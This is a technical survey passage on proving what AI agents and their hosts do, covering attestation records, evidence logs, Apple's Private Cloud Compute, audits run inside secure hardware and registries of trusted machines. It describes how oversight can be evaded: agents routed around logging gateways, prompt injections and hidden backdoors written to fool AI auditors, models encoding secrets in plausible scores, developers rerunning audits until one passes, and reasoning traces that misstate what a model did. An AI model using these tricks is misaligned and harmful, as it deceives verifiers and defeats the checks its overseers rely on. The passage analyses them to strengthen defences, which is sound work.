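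The policy hash means little until someone trustworthy has read the policy, because a policy that allows every payment also has a valid hash. Siddique (2026) states in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that attestation does not prove that the policy is the right one. Imran Siddique is OPAQUE's chief platform officer, so this is the project's own account of its limits. A valid record also doesn't show that a payment was correct, safe or lawful, since an agent tricked by a forged invoice can pay it without exceeding its spending limit.

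The record also omits anything that bypasses the gateway. Khare notes the same limit in a similar logging tool. If the payments agent has a second password for the bank, or can open its own network connections, it could make a fourth payment while the record showed only three calls. The operator therefore has to block every route around the gateway. AgenTrust offers an experimental Linux sandbox for this, but the verifier then needs evidence about the sandbox too.

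The record also does not cover what the bank's tool server does after it receives a call. That server runs outside the TEE, so the gateway can show that it forwarded a payment request, but not that the bank made the payment or reported it truthfully. Siddique describes attestation of the tool server as future work.

Some calls may also be in a different record. Since July 2026, MCP has let successive requests go to different servers, and Siddique points out that no single component then observes the whole interaction. The gateway can sign a record for each call, but by default it signs one per session. A partner can't tell from a flawless record of one session whether there was another.

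### Two proposals for keeping the evidence

Two Internet-Drafts, both now expired, address the problem through the records rather than the hardware. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, Emirdag (2026) proposes that an independent "evidence custodian" hold the records. SCITT is an Internet Engineering Task Force design in which one party signs a statement and another enters it in an append-only log and returns a receipt. Here the operator signs the statements, and the custodian must have no financial or operational interest in what the agent does.

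The operator has to file one record for every "material" action, such as a payment, a contract or a decision about somebody's credit. Each record carries a sequence number and a hash that links it to the previous one:

new chain hash = *H*(hash of the record, previous chain hash, time, agent's identifier).

If record 41 follows record 39, the verifier knows that a record is missing. Emirdag suggests that such gaps would expose suppressed records even if an attacker controlled the recording software, but this works only if the missing action had already received a number. If an operator never records a payment, the next record gets number 40 and the chain looks complete. The custodian also rejects records that arrive more than five minutes after their capture time, but the operator's own software supplies that time.

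To protect private data, the operator can blank out a field before signing and add a "redaction receipt" that contains a plain SHA-256 hash of the original value. Payment records must include at least one of these receipts. This creates the guessing problem described above, and the receipt includes the field's name, so an attacker knows what kind of value to try. Card numbers are hardly safer than amounts. Someone who knows the first six and last four digits of a 16-digit number has a million possibilities left, and the check digit cuts them to 100,000. The draft restricts access to the records, but the custodian still has the hashes, and the redaction was supposed to keep the raw data from the custodian. Adding a salt to each receipt would fix this.

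*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed record that contains the user's messages, the model's replies and written reasoning, and every tool call with its result. For programming work, it can also show which files the agent changed. An investigator could use this record to see why the agent paid a particular invoice, which Emirdag's hashes alone cannot reveal. But the record may contain a lot of personal data and trade secrets, so it needs strict access control and is poorly suited to sharing with a business partner.

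Even a full transcript may not explain the agent's behaviour. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a model's visible reasoning can differ from the process that produced its actions.

Their draft doesn't create a custodian, but its records fit into SCITT logs, and it plans to use remote attestation as evidence of how the recording was made. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a later draft, takes up the same idea. Emirdag leaves the recording method open and has no hardware check on it. The proposals would work better together, because a gateway in a TEE makes it harder to falsify entries as they are written, and an outside custodian makes it harder to lose or replace them afterwards. Emirdag concedes, though, that if the operator and custodian collude, they can invent or suppress evidence, and anyone who relies only on that custodian's receipts won't detect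 it.

### Whom the verifier has to trust

A verifier that accepts the sample TRACE record relies on at least four trust anchors. Different parties can withdraw these anchors, with different effects on old records.

| Anchor | Who can withdraw it | What happens to old records |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker's key | The chip maker, by revoking a chip's certificate or declaring its firmware out of date | They become doubtful if the weakness already existed when the chip signed |
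| Appraisal service | Its operator, or a verifier that stops accepting it | Another service can repeat the check if somebody kept the signed hardware report |
| Identity domain | Whoever runs the domain's certificate authority | Verifiers can check the agent's name only if they have the domain's old keys |
| Log | Its operator, by closing it, or a verifier that stops accepting it | Saved proofs still work, but a web address alone does not |

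The appraisal service could become the most powerful of these in practice, because few businesses will examine hardware reports themselves. In Siddique's proposed model, anyone can produce evidence with free software, but a commercial business vouches for it at scale, much like a certificate authority. Siddique concedes that this would bring back some of the concentration that an open format is supposed to avoid. A month later, announcing the move to the Linux Foundation, Siddique said it meant that "no single company gets to define what counts as proof". The foundation gives the format neutral governance, but it does not determine whose appraisals verifiers will accept.

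The sample contains a hash of the operator's policy but only a web address for the rules that the appraisal service applied. If the service later edited that page, an auditor could not tell from the record what "affirming" had meant at the time.

### Old records after a key is withdrawn

A bank deciding whether to deal with an agent today can reject any record signed with a revoked key. An auditor examining last year's payments has the harder task of determining whether the key could be trusted at the time of signing.

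Routine key replacement is easy to handle. Emirdag requires operators to change their signing keys at least once a year and custodians to keep the old public keys, so that old signatures can still be checked.

Theft of a signing key is harder to handle, because the thief can backdate a new record and sign it. Suppose somebody steals a key on 1 March, the operator finds out on 1 May, and an auditor receives a record dated 10 February. If an independent log accepted the record that day, the thief can't have made it, but if nobody logged it, the thief could have written it in April. Records logged between 1 March and 1 May are doubtful whatever date they carry, and if nobody can establish when the theft happened, records logged earlier are doubtful too.

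The log also protects against a dishonest operator. Without it, an operator could disown an embarrassing record by claiming that someone had stolen its key and forged the record. That claim would be much harder to believe if the record had been logged before the alleged theft. Chrome similarly relied on log timestamps when it stopped accepting new Entrust certificates. TRACE's protection was still incomplete in July, when Siddique described the logging of each record as work in progress.

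Logging helps less when the fault is in the chip. Siddique notes that researchers have extracted attestation keys from fully patched AMD and Intel machines that they had physical access to. Someone with such a key can forge a hardware report for software that never ran, then log the record promptly with the correct date. The log would show when the record appeared, but not whether a real TEE produced it. Once the chip maker revokes the key, an auditor would need other evidence, such as the bank's own payment records, to tell that chip's genuine records from the forged ones.

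## Checking hidden software: Apple's published server code and audits inside secure hardware

The software hash in a TRACE record or any other remote attestation lets a verifier detect when an operator has changed the software, but it doesn't show what the software does. An operator could write a payments agent that copies every invoice to a competitor, run it in a TEE and still get a valid attestation.

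Outsiders usually can't trace the hash back to source code either, because most deployments are not reproducible. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 TEE deployments and found that 91% were not reproducible. Four in five lacked the source code or a reference copy of the finished program, both of which outsiders need to attempt the check.

Operators can earn trust by publishing their software, as Apple largely does for its AI servers. To keep the software secret, they can instead have a program examine it inside a TEE and release only the findings.

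### What Apple publishes

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's service for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Its servers have to decrypt a request to answer it. Apple promises that they delete the data afterwards and that even its own staff can't read it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the announcement from 2024, describes how outsiders can check the software behind these promises:

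1. Apple signs each release of the server software and enters its measurements in a public transparency log.
2. Each server attests to the code it is running.
3. The user's device looks for those measurements in the log. If it finds them, it encrypts the request to keys held by servers that passed the check. If not, it sends nothing.
4. Apple publishes the finished software within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out first. Researchers can then check it against the log.

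The device checks only the log, so a release could handle requests for up to 90 days before researchers can examine it. They might discover spying code late, but Apple could not remove the release's entry from the log without detection.

The log also makes it risky for Apple to prepare a special release for one person's requests, since that release would need its own entry. Targeting one person is also hard because an outside company's relay hides the device's internet address, and the system that assigns servers receives nothing that identifies the user. An attacker who had compromised a few servers therefore could not steer a chosen person's requests to them.

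Apple opened its research tools to everyone in October 2024, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024). Researchers can use them to start a PCC release on a Mac, send it requests and modify it to see how it behaves. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* also lists the company's rewards, which include up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover.

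| Part of PCC | What outsiders get |
|---|---|
| The code for attestation, for the device's checks and for filtering server logs | Source code, under a licence that limits its use |
| The rest of the server software, including the operating system | Finished programs, which researchers can run and take apart |
| AI models | Demonstration models for use with the research tools |
| Signing keys and the choice of what to release | No access, because Apple alone controls them |

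None of this code is open source in the usual sense, which would allow anyone to reuse and modify it. Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026), in *πCreds*, object that users must still trust Apple's internal audits of its unpublished source code. This slightly overstates the problem, because researchers can analyse a compiled program without its source, as they routinely do with malware. But doing so takes far more skill and time than reading source code, and a backdoor disguised as an ordinary bug is easier to miss.

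### Reproducible builds

With a reproducible build, outsiders can read the source code and confirm that it produced the program in the TEE. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different programs, because the compiler may record the time or a folder name, or use a newer version of a library. To make a build reproducible, developers have to remove these differences and specify the exact version of every tool. A verifier can then compile the source, compute the measurement and compare it with the attested one.

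*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) lists what a verifier needs to rebuild software: the complete set of build tools, an environment that always gives the same result, and about as much computing power as the original build. Rebuilding is practical for small programs. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) uses it to check a relay that passes requests to AI models. Each client rebuilds the relay from source and accepts the operator's published measurement only if it matches the client's own result and appears in a public log. The relay is small enough for one user, or the user's coding agent, to review, though a reviewer can still miss malicious code.

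Researchers checking Apple's server software compare the finished program's measurement with the log instead of rebuilding the program from source. This is quicker and doesn't require Apple to release all its source code, but the researchers can't confirm that Apple built the program from the code it does publish.

In an attestable build, a TEE compiles the source and signs a statement that links the hash of the source to the hash of the resulting program. Verifiers don't have to repeat the build, but as *Kettle* (2026) explains, they have to trust the TEE's hardware instead. They also need to know that the build software is genuine. Kettle, a tool for attestable builds, addresses this by making its own releases reproducible. An attestable build also works when the source is secret and outsiders therefore can't reproduce the build.

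### PCC moves to Google's servers

Apple announced on 8 June 2026 that PCC, which had run only on Apple's own hardware, would also use Google Cloud, as MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported. The new servers combine Nvidia graphics processors, Intel processors and a Google security chip.

This means more companies could undermine the system. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two precautions. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two trust anchors from independent vendors. A forger would therefore have to defeat both vendors' protections, as under a two-of-two quorum.

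The software has no such quorum. Apple "retains complete control" over it, and Apple devices accept only releases Apple has approved. Apple has promised to publish all the finished programs for the Google servers too, and to give researchers access to live servers through its bounty programme. It also said the full protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview, so the earliest users did not have all of them.

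### Auditing code that stays secret

A company that sells an agent may not want competitors to have even the finished program. Allen and colleagues describe how it could still offer evidence about the code:

1. The company sends the code to a TEE that contains an AI model acting as auditor.
2. The model looks for problems such as known vulnerabilities, unsafe dependencies and backdoors, and produces a score.
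3. The TEE signs the score together with the hash of the code.
4. When a customer deals with the agent, the agent's own TEE attests to the hash of the code it is running. If the two hashes match, the audit applies to that agent and to any output it attests.

A zero-knowledge proof could also show that secret code has some property, but Allen and colleagues point out that it would not show that the agent is running that code. Properties such as "no unsafe dependencies" are also hard to express in the mathematical form these proofs require.

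Breckenridge and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the survey, have built such an auditor. In their example, a merchant wants to know that a bill-payment service deletes card numbers after use, but the service wants to keep its code private. When they tested the auditor on a toy web server, it found an access key written into the code and a flaw that would let attackers tamper with the server's database queries. The test shows that the process works, but not how many flaws such an auditor would miss in a large program.

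The prototype runs on Google's cloud, where Google rather than Intel signs the attestation. It also relies on a Google service to confirm that the auditing program matches its public source. Breckenridge and colleagues note that a reproducible build would remove the need for this service.

There is a complication when the agent's code is compiled. The auditor reads the source code *S*, but the agent's TEE reports a measurement of the finished program *B*. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, connects the two with an attestable build. If *c* stands for the build settings and *H* for a hash function, the verifier receives three signed statements:

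- the audit links *H*(*S*) and *H*(*c*) to the findings;
- the build links *H*(*S*) and *H*(*c*) to the measurement of *B*;
- the running agent reports its own measurement.

The verifier checks that the audit and build statements record the same source and settings, and that the build and the agent have the same measurement. If so, the audit's findings apply to the running agent, and the verifier has not had to see *S* or *B*. The auditing and building software must be public, because otherwise the verifier would have to trust whoever supplied it. Imamura has tested only the audit statement, using a standard security scanner on a Python script in an Intel TEE.

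### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Code is only part of an agent, and a company may also want to prove how its model performs on safety tests without revealing the weights. The auditor has to keep the test questions secret from the company, which could otherwise train the model to pass.

In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), both sides encrypt their material for a TEE, which runs the test and publishes one overall score, signed together with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Later, a TEE that serves the model to users can attach this score to each answer, so users know the answer came from the model that was tested.

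The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. Amazon's TEE had no graphics processor and little memory, so the model had to be compressed.

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) | Tokens per second | Score on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model in the TEE | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
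| Compressed model on the same number of processor cores, no TEE | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Uncompressed model on a graphics processor, no TEE | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but that figure matches the setup without a TEE. At the paper's own prices, the setup with the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. At these rates, a million-token test with the TEE would cost $58 and take more than six days, compared with $1.20 and under an hour and a half on the graphics processor. For most companies, the delay would be a bigger problem than the price.

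Most of the delay came from running without a graphics processor. The TEE slowed computation by only about 10% on the same number of cores, although it needed a machine that cost twice as much. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors that support TEEs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

The design also lets a company test a compressed model and then deploy the full one, with a TEE certifying that the compressed model was made from the full one. The certificate doesn't show that the two behave alike. In the experiment, the two models' general knowledge scores were 7.5 points apart, though their setups differed in more than compression.

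### Who chooses the questions

A company that orders its own audits can choose easy ones. Imamura warns that a developer could run many audits and disclose only the favourable results, each of them genuine. AI auditors add another problem, because they may give different answers to the same question. If an auditor has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous program each time, and the runs are independent, a developer who tries 20 times has a

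1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

chance of getting at least one pass.

Imamura proposes that verifiers specify which audits they require instead of accepting whatever the developer presents. This prevents a developer from choosing easy tests, but the developer could still rerun a hard test until one run passes. The auditing software could reveal such reruns by entering each audit in a public log before it starts, so that the log also shows abandoned and failed runs. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test in advance.

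*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) lets the verifier choose what to check. The verifier can ask roughly 40 questions, and an AI auditor inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) reads the owner's files and answers each one with true, false, unsure or error, without an explanation.

Rowstron tested the system on the published code for 21 computer science papers, with an AI agent as the verifier. When the agent had a randomly chosen wrong paper, the system correctly concluded in all 21 cases that the code did not implement it. Audits with the correct papers took about 20 to 85 minutes each.

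The more subjective results were less stable. Three questions concerned only the code, such as whether it was complete and whether its cryptography was correct. The choice of paper should not have affected the answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. Rowstron attributes most of these changes to borderline cases, which are also the cases where a developer would gain most from trying again.

The test did not show that the system protects secrets, because Rowstron emulated the TEE on an ordinary computer and the auditor sent parts of the code to a Gemini model on Google's servers. A smaller model inside the TEE would avoid sending code to Google but would probably be a worse auditor.

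### What the answers give away

A verifier who can choose the questions can also use them to extract secrets, for example by asking whether the first digit of a key is 1. Rowstron limits the damage by limiting the replies. One of four possible answers carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, so 40 questions reveal at most

40 × 2 = 80 bits.

Eighty bits are too few to reconstruct a model's weights or a 256-bit key, but the limit applies to each session, and four sessions could in principle reveal the whole key. The owner therefore needs a limit on the total across all sessions, including those with other verifiers who might share their answers. Even a single answer can do commercial harm by confirming that a company uses a particular supplier.

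The time an answer takes can also reveal information. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, for instance 20 minutes, but has not built this. At 20 minutes per answer, a session of 40 questions would last more than 13 hours.

Longer answers can leak more information. Breckenridge and colleagues studied this problem for credentials about people, where a verifier who supplies the AI model could train it to hide a secret in a plausible score. In their example, a model that rates a shopper's expertise gives even scores to men and odd scores to women. A dishonest customer could use the same trick to learn whether a rival's code contains a certain algorithm.

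A fixed public model chosen by neither side makes this much harder, and limiting the result to pass or fail makes it almost impossible. A customer learns little from a pass, though. A detailed report would be more useful, but it would also help attackers if it described a flaw the company hadn't fixed.

### Code written to fool the auditor

An AI auditor has to read files written by the party it is auditing, and these files can contain prompt injections. Rowstron concedes that there is no feasible way to keep injections out without making the audit worse, and relies on deterrence instead. The owner has to commit to a hash of every file before the audit begins. The owner and the auditor also sign the record of what the auditor read, so an owner who cheats leaves signed evidence.

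This would deter a company that fears a lawsuit. But the verifier never sees the files, and only the owner can decrypt the auditor's full reasoning, so someone would have to become suspicious for another reason and then use a contract or a court to get the evidence.

The developer can also hide a backdoor in code that looks harmless. Allen and colleagues list this as an open research question, and Breckenridge and colleagues leave it to future work. Nobody yet knows how often an AI auditor would pass code that an expert designed to deceive it.

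It makes sense to run conventional tools alongside the model because, unlike the model, they can't be persuaded to give a particular verdict. Some provide much stronger evidence than others. As Imamura explains, a program that checks a mathematical proof about the code can establish that a property holds under stated assumptions. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, shows only that nothing failed during that run.

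A verifier could also require several auditors to agree. If each of three auditors had a 10% chance of missing a backdoor, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it only 0.1% of the time. AI models' mistakes are probably not that independent. Allen and colleagues note that different models tend to fail in similar ways, and that prompts that defeat one model's safeguards often work on others. If any backdoor that one auditor missed was also missed by the other two, the risk would still be 10%. Adding a human expert who reads the code under a confidentiality agreement and signs its hash would help.

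Schnabl and colleagues point out that running an audit on several makes of TEE lets verifiers choose which to trust but also increases the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one of them could expose the model and the test questions. Imamura recommends that a neutral company host the machines, because a developer with physical access could forge the results.

### Updates, changed prompts and expiry

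An audit tied to a hash lapses when the operator changes the code. This catches the unannounced updates that the Agent Name Service misses. But an urgent security fix also invalidates the audit, so an operator might delay the fix to keep its certificate. Automated audits reduce this problem because they are quick to repeat. A verifier could also accept a new version for a day or so while the audit runs, although a dishonest operator could abuse that period.

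A changed system prompt is more dangerous, because it can alter an agent's behaviour completely without changing the program's hash. An operator could pass an audit with the instruction to refuse suspicious payments and delete that instruction the next day. Imamura's method works for configuration files and model weights as well as code, so an auditor could examine all the parts together and sign one combined hash:

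*h* = *H*(code, weights, system prompt, tool settings).

The TEE would then have to measure the same parts when the agent runs. If the operator uses another company's model over the internet, that company would have to provide evidence about the weights.

Some of what affects an agent's behaviour will still change after its software is measured. Imamura notes that a program may load a shared library from the machine it runs on, and somebody can update that library without changing the program's hash. An agent also keeps reading new messages and web pages. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem when several organisations train a model together. A measurement taken at the start would not reveal that one of them later skipped the step that cleans its data. Their system attests to each step separately, which reduced training speed by less than 12%.

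Even if nothing about the agent changes, an old audit becomes less informative as researchers discover new kinds of attack and auditing models improve. Verifiers can therefore set an expiry date, such as 90 days after the audit. This requires a reliable audit date, which Imamura's certificates don't supply because they are meant for reuse and contain no fresh challenge from the verifier. An entry in a transparency log would show that the audit took place by a certain time.

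If somebody finds a serious flaw in audited code the day after the audit, customers shouldn't have to wait 90 days. Imamura's design allows certificates to be withdrawn when the TEE itself turns out to be insecure. The chip maker revokes the affected version, the certificates issued under it stop verifying, and the developer has to repeat the audit and the build on an updated machine. Unless the build is reproducible, this may produce a slightly different program, which the developer then has to install on every server.

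A flaw in the audited code doesn't trigger any of this, because the audit did produce those findings. Verifiers would need a separate list of hashes to reject, and whoever kept that list could cut off any agent by adding its hash.

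## Proof of Cloud: shared registries of trustworthy machines

An audit inside a TEE depends on the machine that runs it. Remote attestation identifies the machine's chip and the code that started on it, but not where the machine is. A server in a guarded data centre and one in the operator's garage can therefore produce equally valid evidence.

The location matters because Intel's and AMD's security guarantees don't cover attackers who can tamper with the hardware. Research published in 2025 showed that physical access to a server can be enough to undermine its attestation, but both companies still treat such attacks as out of scope. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, adds that no software update can fix the weakness in existing chips.

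An operator that rents a server from a large cloud company knows where its agent runs and has a contract to enforce, but its customers have neither that knowledge nor a contract with the cloud company. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) gives the example of a genomics firm whose customers can't confirm that their data are in a reputable facility. The problem is worse when the operator is anonymous, which is common in cryptocurrency, and much of the interest in solving it comes from that industry.

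"Proof of cloud" is a general name for evidence that a machine belongs to a known data-centre operator. Either a group of companies or the owner can vouch for the machine.

### The alliance's list

The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a list of hardware identifiers from machines that its members have checked. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* names eleven members, including iExec, Phala Network, Secret Network and Flashbots. Most members build blockchain services.

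The first attestation ceremony took place at Devconnect, an Ethereum conference. According to zkVerify (2025), another member, the participants attested five machines at the hosting firms OVH and Leaseweb. They ran prepared scripts, sent the machines random challenges, verified the replies as they arrived and compared hashes of the results. They also exchanged files for a later audit.

These steps could show that five genuine machines were responding at the time, but not where they were. zkVerify says the alliance also uses audits and facility visits, but doesn't specify which it used for the five machines. iExec describes "physical inspection ceremonies" at data centres with biometric locks and armed guards.

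A verifier uses the list through a server whose software the alliance publishes. Proof of Cloud Alliance's *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server* describes the procedure:

1. The verifier submits the agent's hardware attestation.
2. The server checks the chip maker's signature and extracts the machine's identifier.
3. It looks for the identifier on the approved list and on a separate list of revoked machines.
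4. If the machine is approved and not revoked, the server returns a signed token with the machine's identifier, the time and the software measurements.

This helps against stolen attestation keys. A forgery made with a key from a server in someone's garage would carry that server's identifier, which should not be on the list. However, the token doesn't show that the software is acceptable, so the verifier still has to check the measurements and its own nonce.

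zkVerify writes that several members sign each entry and that no single group can approve one alone. The tokens have weaker protection by default. The server has an optional mode that requires several signatures, but in its ordinary mode one server signs alone. Whoever controls that server's key could issue a token for a machine that the members never approved, so a careful verifier should insist on the multi-signature kind.

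The Proof of Cloud Alliance's rules are still at an early stage. Its *Proof of Cloud Website* lists a draft charter, numbered 0.1, and an online application form for organisations that want to take part in governance. iExec says a group of independent members "must all sign off" on a machine, but neither iExec nor zkVerify says how large that group is or who chooses it.

The Ritual essay reports that the alliance plans three levels of checking: human witnesses, cryptographic evidence of location, and continuous monitoring. Only the human witness level was running in the first half of 2026. The alliance also promised an append-only public log in its charter, but outsiders could not yet search it.

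### Letting the owner vouch

Google offers a public lookup for its own machines. An attestation from TDX, Intel's TEE for virtual machines, comes with a certificate that contains an identifier for the physical machine. A verifier sends this identifier to Google's registry in a single web request and learns whether the machine is Google's. Flashbots, which runs trading infrastructure for Ethereum, has added the check to its verification software. Google is the trust anchor, and the lookup doesn't cover other companies' machines.

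Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement would let any owner do something similar. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains the design from Intel's technical report:

1. The owner records the permanent identifier of each processor it buys.
2. When a machine first starts, it generates a second identifier, which a factory reset replaces. Intel signs a statement that ties this identifier to the machine's processors.
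3. The owner signs an endorsement stating that the machine with this second identifier belongs to it.
4. The machine's attestations include the second identifier, and the verifier matches it with the endorsement.

A smaller host such as OVH could therefore vouch for its servers on the same technical terms as Google. But when the Ritual essay appeared, Intel had not released the tools, and AMD had announced no equivalent. According to the essay, hosts also have little reason to invest in the separate first version, because Intel plans to build endorsements into attestations later.

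An endorsement also does not cover the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a server. A dishonest administrator could run a modified hypervisor on an endorsed machine and use it to infer what the agent is doing.

### Data Center Execution Assurance

Rezabek and colleagues, most of whom work at Flashbots, designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) to establish who owns a machine and what state its host software is in. It combines the TEE's attestation with evidence from a TPM, the separate security chip that some TRACE records rely on. The chip maker vouches for the TEE, and the data-centre operator vouches for the TPM.

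The difficulty is making sure that both pieces of evidence come from the same machine. Otherwise, an operator could run its agent at home and borrow the TPM evidence from a rented cloud server. When a customer rents a whole server, the procedure works as follows:

1. As the server starts, its processor measures the host software, including the hypervisor and a program that acts as a virtual TPM. The physical TPM stores these measurements. A certificate from the data-centre operator identifies that TPM as one of its own.
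2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while the stored measurements match an approved set. The physical TPM signs a hash of the matching public key, *K*.
3. The agent's virtual machine puts the hash of *K*, written *H*(*K*), in its own attestation.
4. The verifier sends a nonce. It receives the virtual machine's attestation and a statement signed by the virtual TPM.
5. The verifier checks both certificate chains and both copies of the nonce. It confirms that the key behind the TPM statement hashes to *H*(*K*), and that the two sources report consistent measurements.

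The operator's certificate identifies the machine, and the hash of *K* links the virtual machine's attestation to it. Measurements alone can't identify a machine, because two servers with the same software produce the same values.

DCEA also has a version for customers who rent a virtual machine on a server that the cloud company manages. This version provides less assurance because the company controls both the virtual TPM and the certificates, so the verifier relies more on the company's honesty than on the hardware.

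Rezabek and colleagues proved that DCEA is as secure as an idealized TEE that can truthfully report that it runs in a given cloud. This means no outside observer can tell the two apart, even if an attacker controls all the host software. The proof covers attackers who choose which parts to corrupt before the protocol starts.

The theorem also assumes that the chips are genuine, that nobody physically tampers with them and that nobody can forge their signatures. It therefore does not cover an attacker who has stolen an attestation key, although the risk of such theft is much of the reason location matters. It shows that the evidence is consistent if the data centre is secure, but the verifier must still decide whether the data centre is secure.

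The team built a prototype on whole servers rented from Google Cloud and reports that it adds little overhead to normal attestation. A bigger obstacle is that few data centres give customers access to the TPM and support the measured start, as DCEA requires. AMD's TEE lacks the registers DCEA needs for its comparison, while Arm's design has them but was not yet in chips on the market.

### When a machine leaves the building

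*Mind the Gap*, a short 2026 paper by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, compares DCEA with Intel's scheme. Intel's is simpler to adopt and DCEA covers more of the software, but neither detects when a data centre's own records are wrong. A dishonest operator could remove an endorsed machine and give it to an accomplice. The machine would keep producing valid proof that it was in the data centre until the endorsement expired or somebody withdrew the endorsement.

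The alliance's list and Google's lookup have the same weakness. They differ in who has to act.

| Scheme | Who can withdraw a machine | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance list | The alliance, through a revocation list that overrides approval | Somebody notices, the alliance decides, and each server gets new software |
| Google's lookup | Google | Google updates its registry |
| Intel's endorsement | The machine's owner | The owner resets the machine, revokes the endorsement or lets it expire |
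| DCEA | The data-centre operator | The operator withdraws the TPM's certificate and verifiers find out |

Revocations reach the alliance's servers slowly because the list is part of the software package, and a running server keeps its old list until somebody installs a new version. The published token format includes a time of issue but no expiry date, so verifiers have to decide how old a token may be.

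Suppose a machine leaves its data centre on 1 March. A member notices on 20 March, the alliance agrees to revoke it on 22 March, and the servers update on 23 March. A verifier that accepts day-old tokens could still trust the machine until 24 March, 23 days after the move. Nineteen of those days passed before anyone noticed, and faster updates would save only a day or two.

Phala advertises that anyone can "detect and revoke compromised or relocated hardware immediately". Revocation might be nearly immediate once somebody reports a problem, but immediate detection needs the continuous monitoring that the alliance had not yet introduced. There is no easy technical substitute because, as Rezabek and colleagues note, location estimates from network delays are too noisy, and satellite or mobile-network positioning needs extra hardware.

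### Could a member block a rival?

If every member of the signing group must approve a machine, a single refusal blocks it. A lower quorum makes blocking harder, because with *n* members and a quorum of *m*, it takes *n* − *m* + 1 refusals. If any six of the eleven members could approve a machine, six would have to refuse to block it.

The risk is realistic because members have commercial interests in the list. Phala sells TEE hosting and uses the alliance's checks to reassure its customers. It could gain if the alliance approved its machines quickly and a competitor's slowly. Sensible rules would bar members from voting on machines they profit from and require written reasons for a refusal.

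Revocation is the more dangerous power, since it takes effect even if the machine is still on the approved list. The server's documentation does not specify who decides to revoke a machine. The error message for a revoked machine includes the date but no reason, which would make the decision hard for an operator to appeal. The alliance could let a few members suspend a machine for several days while a larger quorum decided whether to remove it permanently. That would allow a quick response without giving a small group the final decision.

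A blocked operator would have an alternative if verifiers also accepted Google's lookup or Intel's endorsements. Accepting several schemes weakens the alliance's veto but, as in any federation, gives an attacker more authorities to deceive.

### A machine's earlier history

An inspector can confirm that a server is in a locked rack today but can't establish who had access to it last year. If someone extracted a key before the inspection, approving the machine would make that key more valuable. Rezabek and colleagues assume that nobody compromised the machine before it reached the data centre.

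A factory reset offers some protection with Intel's scheme. It replaces the identifier, so forgeries made under the old identity no longer match a current endorsement. Owners should reset a second-hand machine before endorsing it. The reset doesn't help if a technician gains improper access during a later repair.

Given this objection, iExec's description of approved machines as "safe and untampered" is too strong, because no inspection can show that. The list is still useful because an attacker who could previously use any suitable server now has to get access to a listed one, or have prepared one before its inspection. Google is better placed than the alliance to vouch for a machine's past because it can control its servers from delivery onwards. Alliance members who check a server at OVH have to rely on OVH for the server's earlier history.

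### Home servers and large cloud companies

These schemes largely exclude people who host agents at home, because such hosts have the unsupervised physical access that the schemes are designed to rule out. Someone with a suitable Intel server could eventually sign an endorsement for it, but a stranger would have no reason to accept the signature.

Some blockchain networks already apply this distinction. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the 2025 research either already restricted who could join or began to do so. Secret Network lets machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud join without manual approval, because Microsoft's signature shows where they are. Other machines must be on an approved list or be approved by a vote.

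Home hosts might still be able to take part in a few ways. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted certifier could vouch for machines outside data centres if they had tamper-evident cases and recorded intrusions. Darkbloom, a project from Eigen Labs, runs AI models on ordinary Macs, but it relies on the operating system to keep the owner out and lacks the encrypted memory of a server TEE. Researchers are also working on open hardware that would resist tampering by its own owner, though the Ritual essay predicts that this will take years.

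One reader of the essay asked whether its argument amounted to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that these companies' guarded buildings close the gap that attestation leaves open, but that the drawback is concentrating trust in a few companies. Cloud companies already had power over the machines they host, and these schemes make that dependence visible.

The schemes could still increase that power. If verifiers start to reject every machine without a familiar company behind it, small hosts will lose customers even if their security is good. Intel's design removes the technical barrier for them, but someone still has to decide whose endorsements to accept.

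A large cloud company is also subject to government orders, some of them secret. A registry would show that a machine was in the company's data centre, but not that the company had received such an order. The Ritual essay points out that spreading an agent across several hosts has opposite effects on two kinds of protection. For illustration, suppose that five independent hosts each have a 2% chance of being dishonest:

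- If all five run the same task and a verifier compares the results, a false result goes unnoticed only if all five collude. The chance that all five are dishonest is 0.02^5, or about three in a billion.
- If all five hold the same secret, one dishonest host is enough to leak it. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%.

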